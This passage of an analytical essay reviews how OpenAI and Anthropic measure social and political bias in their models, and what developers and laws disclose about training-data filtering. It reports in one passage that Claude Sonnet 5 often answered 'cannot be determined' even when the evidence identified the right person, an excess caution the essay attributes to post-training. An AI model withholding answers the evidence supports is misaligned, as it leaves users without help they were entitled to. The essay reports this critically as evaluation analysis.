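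Answer quality, including accuracy, didn't vary with the gender or race that a name suggested. Names led to harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% in some subject areas for older models, according to GPT-4o's ratings. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest rates of the six models OpenAI tested. Story writing produced more stereotypes than any of the other 65 tasks. The accompanying paper, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), reports that protagonists tended to have the gender that the user's name suggested, and that users with female-associated names got friendlier and simpler language slightly more often. It also reports that post-training, including reinforcement learning, significantly reduced harmful stereotypes.

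These rates depend on GPT-4o's judgment. It agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time on gender stereotypes, but less often on racial and ethnic ones. The 90% figure is less reassuring if people considered few of the rated pairs harmful. If only 5% were harmful, a grader that called every pair harmless would agree with people 95% of the time. GPT-4o also found fewer harmful stereotypes for race than for gender. The chatbots may have treated racial groups more equally, or GPT-4o may have missed more of the harmful racial stereotypes.

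A more basic limit is that the test detects associations only when they depend on who is asking. If a chatbot makes 95% of the nurses in its stories women for both John and Amanda, the test shows no difference between them. The same is true if it tells both to call the police when they are alone with an Algerian. A chatbot can therefore get a low score and still strongly stereotype the people it describes.

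### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-6

OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it had added the method to its standard tests and would use it in decisions about releasing future models. Its later system cards describe a narrower version. According to the card for GPT-5.5, the test compares only names more common among men with names more common among women. The simulated user gives a name, the model greets the user, and the user makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." GPT-4o grades the differences between the responses.

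The test uses just over 600 prompts, which OpenAI chose because an older model, GPT-4o-mini, often gave biased answers to them. OpenAI considers these prompts about ten times as hard as ordinary requests, so it divides the bias score by ten to estimate bias in normal use.

| Model | Published score | Score before division by ten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0128 | 0.128 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.00997 | 0.0997 |
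| GPT-5.4 | 0.0088 | 0.088 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0112 | 0.112 |

The table shows no clear improvement across the four models. The score fell by 31% from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, then rose by 27% with GPT-5.5. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 as on par with GPT-5.1 and within the confidence intervals of the two models in between. A rough calculation supports this. If each of 600 prompts gave one yes-or-no result, the margin of error for GPT-5.5 would be about ±0.0025, wide enough to include all three earlier scores.

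If read as a percentage, GPT-5.5's score would mean harmful differences in about 1.1% of ordinary conversations, more than ten times the overall rate OpenAI reported in 2024. This doesn't show that bias has grown, because the 2024 rate came from ordinary requests and the newer score depends on an approximate correction for difficulty. The mismatch is a good reason to use the score only to compare models on the same prompts. Even that comparison could miss new problems, since the prompts were drawn from an earlier model's failures and a newer model may have different weaknesses.

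OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, describes the same test but shows the results only in a chart. Unlike the GPT-5.5 card, it gives no scores in the text or comment on whether the new models did better or worse. In August, OpenAI made an updated GPT-5.6 the default for everyday chats on free accounts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) has no bias section between its sections on factual errors and severe risks, where the July card had one.

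None of the 12 main sections of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) is about bias, and the appendix on the smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna has no bias section either. The card does report whether the models give hateful answers to requests that combine text and images, but this tests for openly offensive output, not stereotypes.

OpenAI explains in the same card that it retired two tests of resistance to malicious instructions because recent models did so well that the tests were no longer useful. The card's safety overview and change log don't explain why the bias section is missing. The same reason doesn't seem to apply, since the last numerical score on the difficult prompts, 0.112, left plenty of room for improvement. OpenAI may still run the test internally, but without published results, outsiders can't check whether GPT-6 reversed or continued the earlier pattern.

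### Anthropic's bias results

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, has separate sections on BBQ, political even-handedness and election integrity. According to its summary, Opus 5 performed comparably to its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a group of tests covering bias and integrity, harmful requests, child safety and users' wellbeing. In June, Anthropic had also said that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 performed much like its previous models on bias and integrity.

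A "comparable" result can be good news if the earlier model did well, but it doesn't show what kinds of errors remain. Opus 5 could match Opus 4.8 overall while doing better on questions about religion and worse on questions about disability. The summary is also too broad to support a conclusion about any one group, because it combines social bias with several unrelated kinds of safety.

The table below compares the social bias tests that the two companies have described. It leaves out political tests and other developers, some of whom may test different groups or languages.

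| Developer | Test | Groups | Languages | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | First-person fairness, 2024 study | Two genders, four racial and ethnic groups | Mainly English | Harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases |
| OpenAI | First-person fairness, GPT-5.5 | Men's and women's names | Unspecified, with English examples | 0.0112, with no clear change since GPT-5.1 |
| OpenAI | First-person fairness, GPT-5.6 | Men's and women's names | Unspecified, with English examples | Shown only in a chart |
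| OpenAI | No bias section for GPT-6 Astra | – | – | – |
| Anthropic | BBQ, Claude Opus 5 | Nine kinds, including race, religion and disability | English in the original BBQ | Bias and integrity results comparable to those of Opus 4.8 |

The companies' scores can't be ranked against each other. BBQ measures whether a model stereotypes the people in a question, while OpenAI's test measures whether it stereotypes the person asking, so a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

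### Political even-handedness

Both companies have also developed tests of political bias. Anthropic's stated goal in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) is for Claude to treat opposing political views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. The company announced an automated test for this and ran it on six models.

The test compares answers to requests from opposing sides. For example, one prompt might ask for an essay arguing for admitting more immigrants and another for an essay arguing for admitting fewer. If the first produces a detailed argument and the second a few hedged paragraphs, the model hasn't been even-handed. Another model grades each pair of answers, because people couldn't quickly check the answers to thousands of prompts.

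The choice of grader can affect the result. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader and treated the probability it assigned to each possible grade as a measure of its confidence. A pair with a 0.6 probability of being graded even-handed would pass at a threshold of 0.5 but fail at 0.7. For its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic had OpenAI's GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. GPT-5's probabilities weren't available, so Anthropic couldn't match the two graders' thresholds exactly.

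The graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic's staff examined the answers and found that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The disagreement was therefore partly about what counts as even-handed. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the check, but having a developer's own model grade its competitors is still a weakness in the method.

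OpenAI based its bias test on its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*, the company measured objectivity on 500 prompts and reported about 30% less political bias in GPT-5. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be "objective by default" because it believes bias undermines trust. It also calls political bias an open research problem, with no agreed definition and no method that removes it completely.

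Political tests now get more space than social ones in Anthropic's cards. In the Opus 5 card, even-handedness takes up about three pages, BBQ about two and election integrity about two. The election section includes a new set of longer conversations, in which Opus 5 gave fewer failed or borderline answers than Opus 4.8. Another card uses the same three headings, with about two pages for each. In both cards, political questions take up about two-thirds or more of the bias and integrity pages. Page counts are a crude measure of effort, though, and a familiar test like BBQ needs less explanation than a new one.

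A test of political even-handedness can't replace a test of social stereotypes. A model could write equally thorough essays for and against immigration and still make most of the burglars in its crime stories immigrants. Political tests are meant to check whether a model treats opposing viewpoints fairly, but people can also be stereotyped as members of groups that have no opposing side, such as nurses or wheelchair users.

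### What the tests leave out

These tests leave out most of the world's languages. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that its study focused on English and on common American names. Claude usually replies in the user's language, and Anthropic says the quality of Claude's output varies by language, so English BBQ results may not hold in other languages. Translating the questions would only partly solve this, because the StereoTales experiment found that many harmful associations appear in only some languages.

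Neither company's test varies the user's dialect, even though Hofmann and colleagues found dialect prejudice. OpenAI could adapt its method fairly easily by sending the same request in two dialects under one name. Native speakers would need to check the dialect versions carefully, since a clumsy imitation might change the answers for reasons unrelated to prejudice.

The tests also leave out long tasks. In OpenAI's test, the model answers one request after a greeting, and a BBQ question takes only a few words to answer. A model working as an agent might screen applications, write interview questions, summarize the interviews and recommend a candidate. If men passed each of the four stages 52% of the time and women 48%, men would be about 38% more likely to get through all four, because (0.52/0.48)⁴ is 1.38. A test of one short answer could easily miss a difference of four percentage points,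 and it couldn't show how differences build up.

OpenAI already has a method that could help measure bias in ordinary use. Before releasing GPT-5.6, it took past conversations from users who allowed this, had the new model write the last reply again, and used software to estimate how often the replies would break its content rules. It predicted, for example, about 8.6 violations of its harassment policy per 100,000 replies. The company could run the same conversations with different names or dialects and compare the results. This would measure bias directly, without dividing a score on selected prompts by ten. Detecting rare differences would require many conversations, which OpenAI has.

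Developers give images little attention in these tests. The 2024 first-person study covered only text, though OpenAI pointed to separate work on how well its voice system served different speakers. The image tests in the GPT-5.6 card cover hate, extremism, self-harm and erotic content. They wouldn't show whether a model calls a man in hospital scrubs a doctor and a woman in scrubs a nurse. Claude Opus 5 produces only text, so it can't draw stereotyped pictures, but it could still describe people in photos in stereotyped ways.

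The published scores describe models after post-training. Anthropic's tests use the final version of the model with its safeguards unless the card specifies otherwise. This is sensible for predicting how the product will behave, but the scores don't show what the model learned from filtered web data.

Developers could run BBQ on a model before post-training without much difficulty. A pretrained model may not follow instructions reliably, but researchers can compare the probabilities it gives to the three answers. Anthropic already tests several versions of a model during training for dangerous capabilities, so testing earlier versions for bias would extend an existing practice. If a model favored stereotyped answers before post-training and chose "unknown" afterwards, its final score couldn't be attributed to the filters.

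## What developers say about filtering and remaining bias

Without tests of a model before and after filtering, outsiders have to rely on what developers write about their filters in model cards, system cards and, more recently, legally required disclosures. These statements fall into four kinds, which commit a developer to very different things. The examples below are invented.

| Kind of statement | Example | How an outsider could show it to be wrong |
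|---|---|---|
| General warning | "Web data contains social biases." | Hardly any evidence would count against it |
| Named filter | "We remove hateful text with a classifier." | Show that the developer didn't use one |
| Measured effect of a filter | "The classifier removed 2% of sentences about locals and 5% of those about immigrants." | Run the classifier on the same text |
| Measured remaining bias | "The model blamed the immigrant without evidence in 4% of questions." | Repeat the test |

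The largest developers now usually name some of their filters, and some of these developers report a bias they measured. They rarely report how the filters affected that bias.

### Warnings about web data

OpenAI warned in its 2019 model card for GPT-2 that such models reflect the biases of the systems they learn from, and advised developers to study the relevant biases before using one in a product that deals with people. The GPT-3 paper of 2020 said that "internet-trained models have internet-scale biases", and reported that GPT-3 was more likely to follow 83% of 388 occupations with a word for a man than with a word for a woman. In the 2021 paper on CLIP, OpenAI called the training pairs "unfiltered and uncurated". When the researchers offered CLIP some labels related to crime, it applied them to 16.5% of pictures of men and 9.8% of pictures of women.

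Some later warnings are more specific about causes. Microsoft warns in its model card for Phi-4, a small open model, that stereotypes may remain after safety training because some groups appear less often in the data and because the data includes negative stereotypes. Google warns more briefly that its open Gemma models can reflect social and cultural biases in real-world text. Neither company names the groups most affected or estimates the size of the problem in these warnings.

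The Israeli company AI21 writes in *Training data*, a page in its documentation, that the model learned from a filtered version of Common Crawl, Wikipedia, a collection of books and two technical sites. It says the output therefore represents "internet-connected populations", who are mostly "wealthy, younger, and male" and live predominantly in the United States, while poorer and non-English-speaking people are less represented. The passage closely resembles one in OpenAI's 2020 model card for GPT-3.

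AI21's warning is more useful than a general one because customers can see which groups to check. But it describes internet users incorrectly, since about six billion people use the internet and the United States has only about 340 million inhabitants. The description would be more accurate if it referred to web pages, because English and American sites supply far more text than their share of users would suggest.

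AI21 says it filtered all its data for toxicity, safety and similarity. Such filters act on pages and can remove a larger share of one group's writing than another's, so a customer who knows who uses the internet still can't tell whose writing is left. AI21 suggests that customers can make up for some of the gaps by adding their own training data, but it gives no figures they could use to work out how much to add.

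Meta described a different bias when it announced Llama 4 in April 2025. It wrote that leading models had historically leaned left on debated political and social topics, and attributed this to "the types of training data available on the internet". Meta and AI21 could both be right, because a collection of text can overrepresent both wealthy young men and left-wing opinions. But neither company published a measurement of its data to support its account.

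Meta's explanation also leaves out post-training, in which the people or models that rate answers could introduce their own political lean. Meta released versions of two Llama 4 models from before and after post-training, so outsiders could check without Meta's cooperation when the lean appears.

### OpenAI's paragraph on data

OpenAI describes its training data in a standard paragraph that it reuses across its system cards with small changes. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) has the fullest of the three versions below.

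| Card | What the filters target | Tools named |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Poor quality, "potential risks", personal information, harmful or sensitive content | Moderation API and safety classifiers |
| GPT-5.6 update, August 2026 | The same | Safety classifiers |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Personal information | None |

None of the three versions mentions stereotypes, associations or how often groups appear. The only example OpenAI gives of "harmful or sensitive content" is explicit material, such as sexual content involving a minor, though the phrase could be read to include stereotypes. The newspaper feature about the hospital, with its female nurses and suspected immigrants, contains no explicit material.

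The small changes do affect what outsiders can check. The GPT-5 card named the Moderation API, a service that OpenAI offers to other developers for detecting hate, harassment, violence and similar content. Anyone who read the card could send the service a thousand harmless sentences about different groups and see which ones it flagged. They would learn something about the filter, though not what threshold OpenAI had used on its training data. By August 2026, OpenAI had dropped the service from the paragraph and named no other tool that outsiders could try. It had also changed its promise to help "prevent" the use of harmful content to "prevent or reduce", which is probably more accurate, since every classifier misses something.

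In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cut the description of its filters to part of one sentence. But in a separate document dated the day before, it listed quality filtering, deduplication and safety filtering for the same model. The shorter description therefore reflects how much OpenAI chose to describe and is only weak evidence of what filtering it did.

The rest of the cards add little about associations. In a short section on BBQ in the GPT-5 card, OpenAI compares its new models' scores with those of older ones but doesn't relate the scores to the training data. The two later cards have no bias section, but in the Astra card OpenAI writes that its work on alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) extended to "the composition of our pre-training data". OpenAI evidently believes that the choice of pretraining text can shape a model's conduct, as Tice and colleagues found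 in their experiment with text about AI. It could use the same approach for portrayals of social groups, but nothing in the remark suggests that it has.

Anthropic writes even less about what its filters are for. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". "Classification" could mean sorting pages by language, quality, toxicity or subject, and each would have a different effect on the groups in the data. Anthropic used almost the same sentence for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 two months later. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 lists deduplication, safety filtering and quality filtering, also without thresholds or removal rates. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that such brevity is common in their survey of 55 technical reports.

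### What a measurement adds

The Olmo 3 report shows how filtering changed the amount of text, FineWeb's developers examined how it changed which groups appear in the text, and OpenAI examined how it changed the trained model for DALL·E 2. By comparing image generators and counting the words "woman" and "man" in the captions, OpenAI found a problem that it could then correct. A statement that it had filtered out sexual images would not have revealed that problem. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports a similar comparison in the passages on training data in its 2026 cards.

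Measurements of remaining bias are more common. Anthropic, for example, reports that Claude Sonnet 5 correctly answered 72.4% of the BBQ questions that include enough evidence to answer, compared with 88.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic attributes nearly all of the difference to Sonnet 5 answering "cannot be determined" when the text had identified the right person.

The new model was slightly more likely to avoid naming the person the evidence identified when the right answer went against a stereotype. In Anthropic's example, an elderly man helps a younger man who is struggling to remember an event. The model was a little more likely to avoid naming the person with the poor memory than when the roles were reversed. Its bias score was 1.93%, which under BBQ's usual formula means that about 51% of its definite answers fitted the stereotype. The loss of accuracy is more significant than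 this tiny bias. A customer who wants to use the model to summarize complaints about staff, for example, now knows to check whether it avoids naming people the evidence identifies.

Anthropic's card reports a measured remaining bias but doesn't connect it to the filters. Deduplication and classification could have raised the score, lowered it or made no difference. The excess caution looks more like a product of post-training, which teaches models when to decline, but Anthropic doesn't give a cause.

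### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring information about bias in training data. Under Annex XI, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation of where the data came from, how they selected and filtered it and, where applicable, "methods to detect identifiable biases". Developers of free and open models are exempt unless their models pose a systemic risk.

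Developers have to give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, but they don't have to publish it, so outsiders may not see it. The annex requires developers to describe their methods of detecting bias but doesn't explicitly require the results. A developer that describes a test for links between nationality and crime may satisfy the wording without revealing how strong the links were.

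The public instead gets a shorter document, a summary of the training data that follows a European Commission template. Developers have had to publish one for new models since August 2025. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could start enforcing this requirement on 2 August 2026, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) follows a template that has no questions about bias or social groups. The section on data processing has questions about how the developer respected copyright owners' wishes and removed illegal content. OpenAI could have described its quality filters or a check for bias in the optional box for other relevant information at the end of that section, but it wrote "N/A".

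California's law, known as AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems released since the start of 2022, according to the text reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites. The law firm Jones Day (2025) counts 12 required items, including the sources and owners of the data, the number of data points, and whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material. None of the 12 is about bias. The law does cover cleaning and processing, but the trade publication PYMNTS points out that the law doesn't define how much detail is enough. Conventus Law, a legal news site, adds that the law provides no compliance mechanism.

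OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in fewer than 300 words. The table compares it with OpenAI's European summary for GPT-6 Astra.

| Subject | European summary | California summary |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | "Trillions of tokens" of all kinds of content |
| Public datasets named | Common Crawl | None |
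| Models used to write synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed others | None named |
| Processing | Filters for quality, duplicates, safety, personal information and illegal content | "A variety of techniques", and steps to reduce personal information |
| Start of collection | About March 2013, for crawled data | About 2018 |
| Social bias | Nothing | Nothing |

The European summary is more informative mainly because the template's questions are more specific. It has a box for the names of large public datasets, so OpenAI named one. Another question covers which models wrote the synthetic data. Cho and colleagues found that harmless-looking text from one model can pass its biases on to another, so a researcher who finds the same stereotype in GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra can now investigate synthetic data, as well as the web, as a possible source.

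Even so, the template allows very broad answers. The top box for text starts at 10 trillion tokens, so models trained on 11 trillion and 100 trillion tokens would fall in the same box. OpenAI describes Astra's text as having "strong English coverage" but gives no percentage. The two starting dates also don't match. The 2013 date may refer to pages that someone else collected before OpenAI was founded in 2015, but the summary doesn't explain it.

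OpenAI ends its California disclosure by referring readers to its system cards for more information. The latest card contains only one sentence about GPT-6 Astra's data.

Other companies' disclosures are similar. The law firm Goodwin (2026) found that Anthropic's has more structure and context than OpenAI's, but that neither company names specific datasets. Goodwin expects many smaller developers to follow the two companies' example. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) had already listed "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets", a description that would fit almost any commercial model. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, argues from the formatting that Claude wrote Anthropic's disclosure and that the companies aren't taking the law seriously. Formatting is weak evidence of authorship, and a model could still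 write a detailed disclosure. The lack of detail is better evidence that the companies aren't taking the law seriously.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) notes that researchers had campaigned for data disclosures that would work like the nutrition facts on food. A nutrition label gives amounts per serving, so a shopper can choose the product with less salt. The disclosures under both laws are closer to a partial list of ingredients. A hospital choosing between two chatbots couldn't use them to find out which model associates nursing with women less strongly.

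### The transparency index

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) made the widest comparison of developers' disclosures in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. They scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company discloses how much energy it used for training. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three years, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

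The fall overstates how much companies changed, because the researchers also changed the indicators. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers raised the standard for several indicators so that companies would get credit only for useful information. But some of the decline is real. Wan and colleagues found that some companies had stopped disclosing facts they used to publish, and only 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

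Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Three indicators cover which filtering methods a developer uses, what each method is for, and how the developer carries it out. The phrase "deduplication and classification" would partly meet the first of these but do little to meet the other two. Other indicators cover the mix of languages and subjects in the data.

However, none of the index's 34 indicators on data, computing and other resources covers how often social groups appear in the data, how the data portrays them or whose text the filters remove. A company could satisfy every indicator on data without disclosing anything about associations. The index gives credit for testing a finished model's risks, which can include bias, but those tests come too late to show what the filters did.

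Releasing a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) doesn't guarantee openness about data either. DeepSeek and Alibaba both release weights, and they scored 32 and 26. The clearest difference was that companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored about five times as high as the rest on the indicators about data and other resources. Business customers may ask more questions before they buy.

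The index covers models from 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, so it doesn't include disclosures made after the new laws. Those laws may not reverse the trend. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that recent legislation and voluntary commitments increasingly have companies disclose information privately. Annex XI has companies disclose information this way.

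### Reasons for saying little

Trade secrecy is the reason developers give most often. According to Goodwin's analysis, as reported by PYMNTS, companies regard how they select and treat training data as core intellectual capital, and fear that detailed disclosures would let competitors copy their methods. This argument is serious because a quality classifier can raise a model's test scores considerably, and a competitor who knew the classifier's training examples and threshold could get the same benefit with much less work.

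Elon Musk's company xAI has made this argument in a court challenge to AB 2013, and also argues that the law is too vague because it doesn't define terms such as "high-level". The wiki article *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)* cites legal commentators who think OpenAI's and Anthropic's compliance weakens xAI's case, because it suggests that a company can obey the law without giving away secrets. That is a reasonable point about the law, but the two companies kept their secrets by disclosing very little, so their example doesn't show that a detailed disclosure would be harmless.

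Legal risk is another plausible reason. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over books, and a company that names its datasets makes it easier for copyright owners to find their work in them. Publishing a bias measurement could also create legal risk, since someone rejected by a hiring tool might use the figure as evidence. Companies also have some reason to worry about misuse. Spammers who know a filter's rules can write pages that pass it, and a published list of terms for filtering out dangerous biology could help someone find the documents it was meant to exclude.

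Open projects provide a partial test of these reasons. The developers of Olmo 3 and FineWeb describe their filters in detail, and the Swiss universities behind the open model Apertus have released the code they used to prepare its data. Google's C4 blocklist has been public for years. Spammers may have exploited some of this material, but researchers have certainly used it, and nearly everything outsiders know about whose writing filters remove comes from public filters and datasets.

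These projects can't settle the question of trade secrets, because most of their developers don't depend on selling the model. IBM is a better test, since it sells its models and still scored 95. But IBM competes for business customers who value documentation, so its experience may not apply to a company competing closely with others to build the most capable chatbot.

A more basic problem is that all three reasons apply much more to how a filter is built than to its effects. OpenAI published the drop in the words "woman" and "man" without releasing its images, its classifiers or their thresholds. A language model developer could similarly run its filters on 10,000 sentences about each of several groups and publish the percentage removed for each group. A competitor would learn almost nothing about how to build the filter, and a copyright owner would learn nothing about which books were in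 the data. The figures might embarrass the company or help someone bring a discrimination claim, but they would be useful to the public for the same reason.

Running an existing filter on a small sample costs little, so cost isn't a convincing objection to such a count either. Training large models with and without each filter would be expensive, but developers could use small models, as most academic studies do.

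The most likely remaining explanation is that companies lack an incentive. Wan and colleagues suggest that the major companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but gain little from reaching the top. A company that published removal rates for each social group could expect criticism that competitors would avoid by not publishing theirs. A legal duty that applied to all of them would remove that disadvantage, and the Commission could create one by adding a question to the third part of its template.
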